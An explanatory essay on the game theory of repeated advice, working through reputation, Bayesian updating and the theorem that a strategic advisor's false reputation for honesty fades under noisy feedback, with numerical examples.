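# Impermanent reputations and the need for verifiable feedback on advice

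## Advisors, reputations and feedback

In game theory, a person's reputation is the probability that others assign to that person being of a certain kind, given their record. The theory of advice applies this idea to a well-informed *advisor* who repeatedly advises *receivers*, who then decide whether to follow the advice. Examples include brokers advising clients, referees advising journal editors, and civil servants advising ministers. Some advisors are honest by nature and others only while it benefits them, but both may give the same advice for years. Receivers can tell them apart, if at all, only through *feedback*, meaning any later signal about whether the advice was right.

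Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved the central theorem of the subject in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. They showed that advisors who are honest only while it benefits them cannot keep a false reputation forever when feedback is noisy. This seems at odds with an older theorem that the same advisors, if patient, earn almost as much as those bound to honesty. Both theorems follow from the same small model.

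### The model

In each period of the model, the advisor learns something that the receiver does not know, such as whether a share is overpriced, and makes a recommendation. The recommendation is either honest or *slanted*, meaning shifted towards the advisor's interest and away from what the advisor believes is true. The receiver does not know which it is, and either follows or ignores it. Feedback may then arrive. The next period brings a new question and, in most of the theorems, a new receiver, who reads the record that earlier receivers left and cares only about the current question.

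Cripps and colleagues illustrate their argument with a two-by-two game that can be relabeled as a game of advice. The advisor's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Receiver follows | Receiver ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Advisor is honest** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Advisor slants** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Slanting earns the advisor one unit more than honesty, whatever the receiver does. The receiver does better to follow honest advice and ignore slanted advice, so following is better on average only if the chance of honesty is above one half. (If the chance is h, following yields 3h and ignoring yields 2h + (1 − h), which is larger whenever h is below ½.) Game theorists predict play by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. If the game is played once, its only equilibrium is for the advisor to slant and the receiver to ignore the advice,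 which gives each of them 1. If the advisor were honest and the receiver followed the advice, the advisor would get 2 and the receiver 3.

This happens because the advice is close to cheap talk. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, defines this as communication in which messages do not directly affect payoffs, so words matter only through what the receiver does after hearing them. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, notes that every cheap-talk game therefore has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the advisor's messages bear no relation to the facts, the receiver ignores them, and neither has a reason to change. The game in the table is not pure cheap talk, because slanting earns the advisor one unit even when nobody listens, like a commission for pushing a product. In either case, an advisor whom nobody believes has no immediate reason to be honest.

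Repetition helps because receivers are unsure what type of advisor they have. A *type* is a fixed, hidden characteristic of the advisor, and here there are two. The *honest type* always reports truthfully, whatever the incentives. The *strategic type* maximises its own payoff, so it reports truthfully only when that is in its interest. The advisor's *reputation*, written μ, is the probability the receiver assigns to the advisor being the honest type.

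*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) gives some psychological grounds for assuming that an advisor never lies. Its advisors differ in how much lying costs them inwardly, and for some this outweighs anything a lie could gain in that round. Assuming only good intentions would not be enough, because a well-meaning advisor may still lie to protect her reputation, which the honest type never does. Morris studied an advisor who wants exactly what the receiver wants, in a world where other advisors are biased towards one particular decision. Recommending that decision makes her look a little more like a biased advisor, even when the recommendation turns out to be correct. If she cares enough about being listened to in future, she will shade the truth to avoid suspicion, and in the extreme case she conveys no information at all.

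The strategic type's *discount factor* δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. The higher δ is, the further ahead it looks. At δ = 0.9, a payoff ten periods away counts for about a third of the same payoff today. The payoff from the whole game is the average of the payoffs in each period with these weights, so earning 2 in every period gives a payoff of 2.

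### How feedback moves a reputation

Suppose that feedback takes one of two values, right or wrong. Honest advice turns out right with probability p and slanted advice with probability q, where p is the larger. Let them be 0.9 and 0.6: honest advisors make mistakes, and a slanted recommendation often happens to be sound. Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to revise a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its opposite:

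new odds of the honest type = old odds × (probability of this feedback from the honest type ÷ probability of this feedback from the strategic type)

Suppose an advisor has a reputation of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and the strategic type always slants its advice. If the advice proves right, the odds are multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 and the reputation rises to about 14 per cent. If it proves wrong, the odds are multiplied by 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 and the reputation falls to just under 3 per cent.

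The second number in the fraction depends on how receivers expect the strategic type to behave. If they expect it to slant half the time, its advice is right with probability 0.75, and the same good result raises the reputation only to about 12 per cent. If they expect it to be honest for now, the fraction equals 1 and the reputation stays at 10 per cent whatever the feedback. So receivers learn about the type only in periods when they expect the two types to behave differently.

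### When the truth always comes out

In the benchmark case of perfect feedback, the advisor knows the truth and it comes out after every round, so anyone can see whether the advice was slanted. A single slanted answer then destroys the advisor's reputation, because the honest type never gives one.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, explains why a reputation is valuable to an advisor. Receivers do not know whether the advisor is a friend, with interests like theirs, or an enemy, with opposite ones, and can judge the advisor's reliability only from conduct. So even an enemy has reason to give accurate and valuable information for a time, and then, at some point, to exploit the trust this has earned.

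The table illustrates when the strategic type slants. Suppose that receivers follow an advisor with a spotless record and ignore one who has ever slanted. The strategic type earns 2 in every period by staying honest, or 3 once and 1 in every later period by slanting. Slanting therefore gains one unit now and loses one unit in each later period, and those losses have a present value of δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 this is 9, so the strategic type stays honest as long as every question has ordinary stakes. If one question has x times the usual stakes, slanting on it gains x while the loss is still 9, so the advisor slants if x is greater than 9.

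Both types of advisor tell the truth on ordinary questions, so a perfect record on those questions doesn't help receivers tell the types apart. An advisor who starts with a reputation of 60 per cent still has a reputation of 60 per cent after a hundred correct answers to ordinary questions. A receiver who then faces the big question is right to follow the advice, since 60 per cent is above the break-even point, but has a 40 per cent chance of getting slanted advice. Only an honest answer to a question worth lying about would have raised the advisor's reputation.

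Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyse a repeated game in which only the receiver knows how far the players' interests diverge, and one player chooses the stakes of each round. When the possible conflict is large, the stakes start small and grow over time.

Even with perfect feedback, the threat to ignore a liar for ever may not be credible. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, trace it to the saying "fool me once, shame on you" and point out that carrying it out hurts the receiver too. In the table, both sides get 1 when they could get 2 and 3. Parties who can talk will want to restore cooperation, and an advisor who foresees this has less to fear from exposure. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that once renegotiation is possible, no equilibrium brings the receiver close to the best payoff that repetition would otherwise allow.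 A compromise can survive, for instance one in which the expert tells the truth and the receiver refrains from using it wholly to his own advantage. Their model has no hidden types, and their leading example is a minister and a permanent official who must keep working together. The objection probably has less force where each receiver is a stranger consulting a public record, because nobody there can renegotiate.

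### What a reputation is worth

An advisor who exploits a reputation gets one good round out of it. The older theorem gives a lower bound, in every equilibrium, on what the reputation is worth over the whole game. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, considered a long-lived player whose opponents think there is some chance, however small, that it is committed to the fixed action it would most like to commit to. In the table that action is honesty, and an advisor committed to it would earn 2, because receivers would follow its advice. The theorem guarantees a strategic type almost this much, provided it is patient enough.

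A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose the advisor's reputation starts at 1 per cent, feedback is perfect, and the strategic type is honest in every period. A receiver ignores the advice only if he thinks the probability that it is honest is below one half. When the advice turns out to be honest, Bayes' rule divides the reputation by that probability, which more than doubles it. A reputation of 1 per cent can double only six times without exceeding 100 per cent, so at most six receivers can ignore an advisor who is always honest, even though the game never ends. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives the general limit as the logarithm of the starting reputation divided by the logarithm of the break-even probability.

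In the worst case, the six sceptics come first. The advisor then earns nothing for six periods and 2 in each period after that, a discounted average of 2δ⁶, which is about 1.06 at δ = 0.9 and 1.88 at δ = 0.99. The strategic type may behave quite differently in equilibrium, but its payoff cannot be lower than this, because it could always use this strategy instead. Wolitzky adds that receivers follow the advice once they are convinced that the next answer will be honest, even if they never become convinced that they have met the honest type.

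All this assumes that the advisor can stay in business while clients are still sceptical. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that in many settings, the short-lived players' choices affect whether the game continues. For example, an advisor may have to quit if the first six clients leave.

Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended the bound to *imperfect feedback*, in which honest and slanted advice can each produce any result, with different probabilities. The guarantee holds in full under *identification*, the condition that different ways of advising produce different long-run frequencies of feedback. In the running example, this only requires that p and q differ. Cripps and colleagues use their game to show how much the hidden type matters. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.6, their formula caps the earnings of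 a patient advisor whom everyone knows to be strategic at 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), about 1.67. The cap is below 2 because feedback is noisy, so even honest advice sometimes looks bad and draws a punishment. With any positive chance of the honest type, a sufficiently patient strategic advisor earns close to 2 in every equilibrium.

Both versions of the bound measure payoffs from the first period on, so they describe the early part of the game. Wolitzky estimates that roughly the first 1/(1 − δ) periods matter. At δ = 0.99, everything after period 500 makes up less than 1 per cent of the total. A reputation could collapse in period 501 and hardly affect the advisor's average payoff, which is why the bound is compatible with the proof by Cripps and colleagues that the strategic type's reputation eventually collapses under noisy feedback.

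### Four defects of feedback

Perfect feedback would reveal the truth about every piece of advice clearly and immediately, but feedback is often noisy. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisors whose private information is unreliable. A false announcement then doesn't prove dishonesty, since an honest advisor could have made it in good faith, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

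Feedback may also come late. It can take thirty years to learn whether a pension recommendation was good or bad. In the meantime, the advisor keeps gaining from slanted advice, and discounting shrinks the eventual penalty.

In other cases, feedback is available only if the receiver follows the advice. If a patient declines an operation, nobody finds out how it would have gone. Later receivers then can't tell whether the advice was honest or slanted, so an advisor whom receivers ignore can't win them back by being honest. Levine and Fudenberg had to modify their bound for games in which different strategies can produce the same observations, and Cripps and colleagues rule this out by assuming that feedback distinguishes the advisor's actions whatever the receiver does.

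Last, the receiver may get no feedback at all. A *checked question* is one on which the receiver eventually gets some feedback, but much advice concerns unchecked questions. On those, the receiver can judge the advisor only by the advice itself, and if both types of advisor would have given the same advice, Bayes' rule leaves the receiver's odds on the advisor's type unchanged.

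## Why a reputation for honesty fades when feedback is noisy

Noise is the mildest of the four defects, but Cripps and colleagues proved that it is enough to wear away any false reputation for honesty, even when feedback is prompt, public, and given on every piece of advice. This may take a long time.

### The theorem and its assumptions

If the advisor is the strategic type, its reputation converges to zero with probability 1. This theorem holds for every starting reputation strictly between 0 and 1, every discount factor below 1 and every equilibrium.

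The result needs three assumptions, and each amounts to a question one can ask about a real advisor.

The theorem applies only if no single result could prove that the advice was slanted. Cripps and colleagues ensure this by assuming full support, which means that every result has positive probability after every way of advising, whatever the receiver does. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the field, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) require only that every result be possible after honest advice, so the theorem still holds if slanted advice could never produce some of the results.

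The argument that a reputation for honesty fades requires that a long enough record would reveal how the advisor is advising, even while receivers are ignoring the advice. This identification condition is harder to meet when the advisor has more than two ways of advising. Suppose honest advice proves right 90 per cent of the time and slanted advice 30 per cent, and that the advisor can also make safe, obvious recommendations that prove right 98 per cent of the time. An advisor who gives fifteen safe recommendations for every two slanted ones is right exactly 90 per cent of the time. If the record shows only "right" or "wrong", receivers can never distinguish this advisor from the honest type. Formally, the frequencies of results under the different ways of advising must be linearly independent, which takes at least as many possible results as there are ways of advising. In this example, receivers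 would also need feedback on something else, such as whether the advice told them anything new.

The result also assumes that a strategic advisor would slant the advice if receivers were sure to believe it, so honesty met with trust is not an equilibrium of the game played once. Finally, it assumes that a receiver who is certain the advice is honest has exactly one best response, which in an advice game is to follow it.

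### The game with numbers

The two-by-two advice game meets all three conditions. Suppose feedback is slightly more informative than in the earlier example, with a good result 90 per cent of the time after honest advice and 30 per cent of the time after slanted advice.

Cripps and colleagues also specify what the receiver earns from each result, so that his own payoff tells him nothing beyond the public result. With these probabilities, their formulas give:

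| | Receiver follows | Receiver ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Good result** | 3.5 | 2.17 |
| **Bad result** | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Averaged over the two results, these figures equal the receiver's payoffs in the original table, so he still follows the advice when honesty is more likely than not.

Advice is honest if the advisor is the honest type, which has probability μ, or if it is the strategic type and happens to be honest that round. If the strategic type slants its advice with probability s, the chance of honest advice is μ + (1 − μ)(1 − s). This is at least μ, so a receiver who puts the advisor's reputation μ above one half will follow the advice whatever he believes about s.

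An advisor known to be strategic has no reputation to draw on, so only the threat of losing its audience can make its advice credible. Receivers follow it only in rounds when they think it is at least 50 per cent likely to be honest, so in those rounds it must earn at least as much from honesty as from slanting. Slanting gains 1 immediately and raises the chance of a bad result by 0.6, so a bad result must reduce the advisor's later earnings by at least 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, to cancel the gain. But honest advice also ends badly 10 per cent of the time, so the advisor expects to lose at least 0.1 × 1.67, or about 0.17, per round even when it is honest. Honest advice that receivers follow earns 2, which leaves at most 2 − 0.17, or about 1.83. The formula of Cripps and colleagues gives the same ceiling with these numbers.

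A simple equilibrium reaches this ceiling. In every round, the advisor is honest with probability one half, which leaves receivers indifferent between following and ignoring the advice. They always follow after a good result. After a bad one, they follow about 7 per cent of the time if the advisor's discount factor is 0.9. Slanting the advice then lowers the chance that receivers follow in the next round by just enough to cancel the advisor's gain of 1.

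### How the reputation wears away

Suppose an advisor has a reputation of 90 per cent and receivers expect the strategic type to slant 10 per cent of the time. The honest type gets a bad result with probability 0.1, and the strategic type with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16. By Bayes' rule, a bad result multiplies the odds of the honest type by 0.1 ÷ 0.16. The odds fall from 9 to about 5.6, and the reputation from 90 per cent to about 85. The next receiver still believes the advice will be honest with a probability of over 98 per cent, and follows it. If the bad result came from a slant, that slant gained the advisor one unit and lost him almost nothing.

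A habit of slanting advice is much easier to see over a long record. A single slanted answer is hard to tell from bad luck, but over many questions the luck averages out and the effect of slanting adds up. In a thousand questions, an honest advisor will have about 900 good results and one who slants 10 per cent of the time about 840. Luck seldom moves either total by more than 25.

Cripps and colleagues explain why a strategic advisor that notices the danger cannot simply stop slanting. They use *Markov equilibria*, in which everyone's behaviour depends on the record only through the advisor's current reputation. Suppose the strategic type were certain to be honest in some round. Both types would then behave alike, so the result would not change the advisor's reputation, and the future would be the same after a bad result as after a good one. But then the advisor would gain 1 by slanting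 and have no reason to be honest. So the strategic type slants with some positive probability in every round, and receivers learn a little about its type from every result.

The advisor also has a reason not to slant every time. If receivers expected the strategic type to do so, one bad result would cut the advisor's reputation from 90 per cent to 56, and a second would cut it to 16, at which point they would stop following the advice. A patient strategic type would rather be honest than risk that. So in equilibrium it will often mix honest and slanted advice, slanting just often enough that reputation responds to results and honesty brings some reward.

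Benabou and Laroque had already reached this conclusion for their market game in 1992. Cripps and colleagues credit them with showing that the manipulator's type eventually becomes known in every Markov equilibrium. This is consistent with Benabou and Laroque's claim that the public never fully learns the type, because a reputation can shrink towards zero forever without reaching it. Under full support, no finite record reveals the type with certainty.

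Restricting attention to Markov equilibria may exclude few possible payoffs. In *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016) analyse a version in which the receiver moves second and the advisor knows everything that receivers know. Under mild assumptions, they find that Markov equilibria produce the same set of payoffs as perfect Bayesian equilibria, a much larger class in which players may use the record in any way they like. Reputations could still follow a different course in the larger class. A strategic type could be honest with certainty for long stretches because receivers respond to the record in some elaborate way, so the general theorem needs a different proof.

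### The proof

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose that in some equilibrium a strategic advisor's reputation has a positive probability of not fading to zero.

The first thing to establish is that if doubt survives, the two types must have become indistinguishable. A receiver's present belief is already his best forecast of his later belief. In the example, he expects a bad result with probability 0.106, and 0.106 × 0.849 + 0.894 × 0.906 comes back to 0.90. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and a martingale that stays between fixed limits, as a probability must, settles down to some value with probability 1. The changes in reputation from one round to the next must therefore die away. In the two-by-two game, the change after a good result is

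μ(1 − μ) × 0.6s ÷ (probability of a good result)

where s is now the rate at which receivers expect the strategic type to slant, given the record. For this to shrink to zero, either the reputation must approach 0 or 1, or s must approach 0. Identification matters here because the 0.6 is the difference between the two success rates, and if it were zero the reputation would stand still however much the advisor slanted.

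A strategic advisor's reputation cannot approach 1. When the advisor is strategic, the odds of the honest type also form a martingale, so odds that start at 9 average 9 at every later date. The chance that they ever reach 9,000 is at most one in a thousand, and the chance that they grow without limit is zero. The reputation does not approach 0 either, by hypothesis. So s must approach 0, which means receivers come to expect almost perfect honesty from the strategic type as well.

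Next, the advisor comes to know that receivers trust it. It sees everything they see and remembers its own actions, so it can work out what they believe now. It also has to be confident about their future beliefs, because a slant is safe only if receivers will go on trusting it after a bad result. Suppose receivers are 99.99 per cent sure that, if the advisor is strategic, they will go on expecting near-perfect honesty in every later round. The advisor's better-informed estimate may be higher or lower than theirs, but it must equal theirs on average, so there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the advisor is less than 99 per cent sure of the same thing. Receivers can make this calculation too, so they know that a strategic advisor almost certainly knows it has their trust.

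Finally, an advisor who knows this will slant. At a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of one unit in the present round adds 0.1 to the average payoff from the whole game. Payoffs in the table range only from 0 to 3, so a 1 per cent risk that receivers stop following creates an expected loss of at most 0.03. A more patient advisor needs to be surer that receivers will keep following, but for every discount factor below 1 some degree of confidence is enough, and the advisor eventually reaches it. The strategic type therefore slants, and receivers who understand its incentives must expect it to slant with a probability of at least 99 per cent. This contradicts their expectation, on these same records, that it will hardly ever slant, so no such equilibrium exists.

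That last step depends on discounting. In a later paper on the same problem, the three theorists point out that the argument does not carry over to a game without discounting, because a tiny change in beliefs that affects behaviour only in the distant future could still have a large effect on payoffs.

Mailath and Samuelson give a shorter proof, which they credit to Olivier Gossner. Instead of the convergence of beliefs, it uses a bound on the average number of rounds in which receivers give the honest type a substantial probability but predict results noticeably different from those honest advice would produce. After those rounds, receivers either know the type or act as though it makes no difference, and the rest of the argument is the same as above.

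### Honest advisors are eventually recognised

The theorem concerns strategic advisors, but it also implies that receivers eventually become certain that an honest advisor is honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 advisors are honest, and receivers know this but not which ones. Every advisor starts with a reputation of 0.1, so the reputations sum to 100. Because each belief is the best forecast of later beliefs, the sum must still be 100 in the long run. The strategic advisors' reputations fall to zero, so those of the 100 honest advisors must sum to 100. Since no reputation can exceed 1, each of theirs must reach 1.

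Cripps and colleagues use this fact only as a step in another proof, but it is good news for honest advisors who cannot prove their honesty. It depends on strategic advisors giving in to temptation. If they copied the honest type perfectly forever, receivers could not tell the two types apart.

### Why patient advisors still earn so much

Discounting is one reason the impermanence theorem is compatible with the payoff guarantee for patient advisors. Another is that the guarantee holds for a given starting reputation when the discount factor is high enough for that reputation, whereas the theorem fixes both and describes what happens over time. As the reputation falls, the discount factor required for the guarantee rises towards 1 and eventually exceeds the advisor's actual discount factor.

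Even with perfect feedback, the advisor's guaranteed payoff shrinks as the advisor's reputation falls. In the simple counting argument, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reputation of 1 per cent allows for at most six sceptical receivers and guarantees about 1.88. A reputation of one in a billion allows for at most 29 and guarantees about 1.49. At one in 10⁶⁰ the guarantee is 0.27, which is worthless because an advisor whom everyone ignores can already earn 1 by slanting. Noise lowers the guarantee further at each level of reputation.

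Mailath (2007) explains why the advisor lets this happen in *Reputation Effects*, a short introduction to the subject. The advisor could keep receivers following its advice forever by being honest in every round, but it does better by occasionally slanting its advice. When it slants, it gets a payoff of 3 instead of the 2 it would get from honesty, though it eventually loses its reputation as a result.

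The decline need not be smooth. Since any run of results is possible, a strategic advisor may have a lucky streak long after receivers have mostly concluded that it is strategic. Mailath and Samuelson note that such a streak can push the reputation back above its starting level, and the payoff guarantee then applies again. The chance of such a recovery approaches zero as the record grows.

### What happens to the advice afterwards

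Cripps and colleagues also proved that, in the long run, play between a strategic advisor and its receivers settles into an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows that the advisor is strategic. That game has many equilibria, and with the numbers above, a patient advisor can earn anything from 1 to 1.83 in them. It earns 1 when it always slants and receivers always ignore it, and 1.83 in the coin-tossing equilibrium, where receivers do no better by following the advice than by ignoring it.

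They have a partial converse for the bad outcome. It covers any equilibrium of the single round in which each player would strictly lose by departing, such as the advisor always slanting its advice and receivers always ignoring it. Under a technical condition on how payoffs vary at very low reputations, which they suspect is unnecessary, the full game has an equilibrium in which a strategic advisor and its receivers eventually settle into playing that single-round equilibrium in every round, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the advisor is patient enough, this equilibrium of the full game begins with a long period of nearly constant honesty and trust.

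Receivers in this model therefore care about their place in the queue. An early one who follows honest advice gets 3. A late one gets 1 if the advisor has settled into slanting advice and receivers into ignoring it, or 1.5 if the advisor tosses coins. Someone who consults a long-established advisor usually doesn't know his place in the queue, which Cripps and colleagues give as one reason to take long-run results seriously. They add that a regulator would care about late receivers as much as early ones. They conclude that any account of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing the doubt about types.

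### Exceptions

If feedback is perfect, a false reputation can last for ever, as it did when receivers ignored anyone who had ever slanted. Mailath adds a third type of advisor that always slants. The strategic type stays honest if its discount factor is at least one half, and the first receiver is willing to follow the advice if the probability of the type that always slants is below one half. If the honest type starts at 10 per cent and the type that always slants at 20, the first honest answer rules out the type that always slants and raises the honest type's probability to 12.5 per cent, where it stays.

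When feedback isn't noisy, punishment works because it falls only on advisors who slanted their advice. Noise makes it harder for receivers to single out those advisors. Receivers also don't want to punish a well-regarded advisor for one bad result, because each cares only about his own question and the advice is still probably honest.

This suggests that a false reputation can last even when feedback is imperfect, as long as the feedback sometimes includes proof. Suppose that results are noisy, but slanted advice sometimes leaves behind a document that honest advice never could. If receivers permanently ignore the advisor after such a document appears, a strategic type with a discount factor of 0.9 loses future payoffs with a present value of nine units. It will then stay honest permanently if slanted advice leaves proof at least one time in nine. The theorem assumes full support, which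 excludes this case, so it does not rule out a lasting reputation here.

A reputation can also last if honesty is already in the advisor's interest. Suppose a professional body fines slanted advice, at an average cost of 1.5 to the advisor. Slanting now earns 1.5 when receivers follow the advice and −0.5 when they do not, compared with 2 and 0 for honesty. Both types are then honest in every round, and the advisor's reputation never changes. Receivers get good advice but do not learn whether the advisor is honest by character or because of the fine. If the fines stopped, receivers could not use a spotless record to predict what the advisor would do next.

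The remaining exception is a committed type that tosses a fair coin in every round, so that its advice is honest exactly half the time. Receivers have no unique best response to this, and a strategic type with a discount factor above 0.83 can do the same forever, as in the equilibrium that reaches the ceiling of 1.83. The theorem applies again if the committed type is honest even slightly more than half the time. A strategic advisor would most like a reputation for being honest slightly more than half the time, since receivers would still follow its advice and it would earn close to 2.5, but this reputation is also temporary.

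If the committed type is honest only most of the time, the theorem applies even when receivers can see every slant. Cripps and colleagues give the example of a type that is honest three-quarters of the time. A slant then doesn't prove that the sender is strategic, because either type could have produced it, and the strategic type's reputation fades as it would under noisy feedback. They also extend the theorem to many committed types at once and, under further conditions, to types whose behaviour changes with the public record.

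### How well the model fits advice

In the model, the advisor and the receiver choose at the same moment, whereas a person hears advice before acting on it. Dalkıran and Yüksel point out that the order of moves makes no strategic difference if the second player cannot see what the first one did. So the table remains accurate as long as the recommendation gives no clue to whether it is slanted.

Receivers often have some sign of whether a recommendation is slanted before they decide whether to follow it. A client whose broker recommends the fund with the highest commission has more reason for suspicion than one whose broker recommends the cheapest fund. In a second example from Dalkıran and Yüksel, which is closer to this situation, a consultant chooses how hard to work, and the client's supervisor sees a signal of that effort, which is right more often than not, before deciding whether to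 recommend a bonus. Receivers with such a signal can distrust the suspicious recommendations and follow the rest, so a slant may hurt the advisor immediately as well as through its reputation. The 2004 theorem does not strictly cover this case. However, Benabou and Laroque's manipulators also make their announcements before the market reacts, and their type is still eventually revealed, at least in Markov equilibria.

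The table also has no separate entry for what the advisor knows. In reality, an advisor learns new facts each time and chooses what to say about them. The model still applies if we treat "honest" and "slanted" as general policies for turning facts into recommendations. But then there may be many ways to slant, which makes the identification condition harder to meet.

A more serious mismatch is that feedback in the model arrives whether or not the receiver follows the advice. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the alternative, where feedback depends on the receiver's choice, with a shop whose customers first decide whether to buy. In one equilibrium, nobody ever buys, even though the shop may be one that always provides good service.

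### Receivers who keep their beliefs to themselves

In the original theorem, everyone sees the full record, including what each receiver did, so the advisor always knows its own reputation. Real advisors often don't know theirs. A client may listen and then do something else, and what he infers from the result depends on what he did. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004; published in a journal in 2007) extended the theorem to a single long-lived receiver whose actions and beliefs the advisor cannot see.

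The middle step of the proof is difficult because the advisor cannot see the receiver's beliefs. One slant does the advisor almost no harm once those beliefs have nearly settled, but the advisor may not know that they have, and might stay honest out of caution. However, the advisor only needs to know the receiver's past if it affects his future behaviour, and in that case later results keep providing evidence about it until the advisor works it out. So when the receiver behaves as though he is convinced of the advisor's honesty, the advisor eventually becomes convinced that he believes it.

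This requires another identification condition, that the long-run frequency of results also reveals to the advisor whether the receiver is following. For slanting to be worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.9, the advisor need only be nearly sure that the receiver will follow for the next 33 rounds whatever happens, because any loss after that is worth less today than the one unit it gains by slanting. The proof also works when each side sees only its own private feedback.

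A long-lived receiver complicates matters because he may ignore good advice today to influence the advisor tomorrow. Cripps and colleagues therefore assume that the honest type's strategy has "no long-run credibility", meaning that from some date on, the receiver has a clearly best response to it and a strategic advisor facing that response would clearly gain by departing from it. Under these conditions, a strategic advisor's reputation again converges to zero, and for any given game there is a single date by which it has nearly vanished in every equilibrium. The same holds in games with a fixed end, if they last long enough.

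In the long run, the advisor and client again play as though both knew the advisor's type, but in a looser sense. They reach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which their choices may depend on signals that are related to one another. Their private memories of the relationship act as such signals, so they may coordinate in ways that an outsider who sees only the public results could not predict.

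## How many checked answers it takes to recognise an advisor

According to the theorems, receivers eventually recognise a strategic advisor, but this could take ten questions or ten million, depending on how much each checked answer reveals about the advisor's type.

### Evidence per checked answer

After each result, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the advisor's type by some factor. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a receiver can keep a running total of evidence, measured in *nats* if the logarithms are natural. A receiver who starts at even odds needs ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, to reach odds of 99 to 1 that the advisor is strategic.

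Suppose again that honest advice proves right 90 per cent of the time and slanted advice 30 per cent. If the strategic type slants one answer in ten, 84 per cent of its answers prove right. A wrong answer is 1.6 times as likely from the strategic type as from the honest type, so it adds ln 1.6, or 0.47 nats, to the case against the advisor. A right answer is slightly more likely from the honest type and takes away 0.069 nats. When the advisor really is strategic, 16 per cent of the answers prove wrong, so the case against it grows on average by

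0.16 × 0.47 − 0.84 × 0.069 ≈ 0.017 nats per answer

At that rate, it takes about 270 checked answers to collect 4.6 nats.

Statisticians call this average the *relative entropy* between the two types' results. If honest advice proves right with probability p, and the strategic type's advice with probability r, the formula is

r × ln(r ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r) ÷ (1 − p))

Mailath and Samuelson describe relative entropy as the expected error of an observer who predicts results using one distribution when they come from another. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and the average evidence per answer converges to it as the record grows.

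| Share of answers slanted | Answers that prove right | Nats per checked answer | Checked answers to reach 99 to 1 | Slanted answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 1.03 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.31 | 15 | 7 |
| 10% | 84% | 0.017 | 270 | 27 |
| 5% | 87% | 0.0046 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1% | 89.4% | 0.0002 | 23,000 | 230 |

Halving the share of slanted answers roughly quadruples the number of checked answers needed to recognise an advisor. Over n answers, an advisor who slants a share s of them gets about 0.6 × s × n fewer right than an honest one, while luck typically shifts the number of right answers by about 0.3 × √n. The ratio of the shortfall to the typical shift is proportional to s × √n, so if s is halved, n must be four times as large to keep the ratio the same. When s is small, the number of checked answers needed is about 2.3 ÷ s².

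The difference between the two success rates matters as much as the frequency of slanting. If slanted advice proved right 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, the shortfall would halve, and an advisor who slants 10 per cent of the time would be as hard to recognise as one who slants 5 per cent of the time in the table. Slanting is also easier to detect when honest advice is more reliable. If honest advice proved right 99 per cent of the time and slanted advice 39 per cent, which is the same difference as before, it would take only about 60 checked answers to recognise an advisor who slants one answer in ten, because there would be fewer honest mistakes to obscure the slanting.

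Slanting less often also lets an advisor give more slanted answers in total. An advisor who slants every answer can give five before the odds reach 99 to 1, and one who slants 1 per cent can give about 230. But those 230 are spread over 23,000 checked answers, so only a very patient advisor would prefer to slant so rarely.

All these figures are averages. After 270 checked answers, about half of the advisors who slant 10 per cent of the time have passed odds of 99 to 1 of being strategic, but about 7 per cent look more likely honest than strategic by luck. A receiver who wants a 95 per cent chance of reaching 99 to 1 needs about 800 answers. A receiver who starts out trusting also needs more. If the advisor starts with a reputation of 90 per cent, reaching 99 to 1 takes a further 2.2 nats, or 6.8 in total, which means about 390 answers.

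Receivers rarely check everything. If they check one answer in a hundred, the number of questions in each row is a hundred times larger, so recognising the 10 per cent slanter takes 27,000 questions. For an advisor that answers twenty questions a day, that is more than three and a half years. Recognising the 1 per cent slanter would take over three centuries. Even these figures assume that the advisor can't predict which answers receivers will check, because if it could, it would slant only the others.

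### When the slant changes over time

A constant rate of slanting simplifies the arithmetic, but it isn't an equilibrium. If receivers expected the strategic type to slant 10 per cent of its answers for ever, they would keep following its advice even after recognising it, because nine answers in ten would still be honest. Since the advisor couldn't lose its audience, it would then have no reason to be honest at all.

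In equilibrium, how often an advisor slants its answers depends on its record. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, studied a seller who is always tempted to cut quality and whose cost of providing it is private. He found that when this cost could take more than one value, no type of seller mixes high and low quality at every point in the seller's best equilibria. In the equilibria he constructs, a high-cost seller always cheats when buyers are almost sure that her cost is the lowest possible. At other times she mixes, which lets her rebuild the reputation she lost by cheating. Buyers in this model see exactly what the seller did, and no seller is honest by nature, so the details may not carry over to noisy advice. But a strategic advisor probably behaves more like this seller, using up and rebuilding its reputation, than like one that slants a fixed percentage of its answers.

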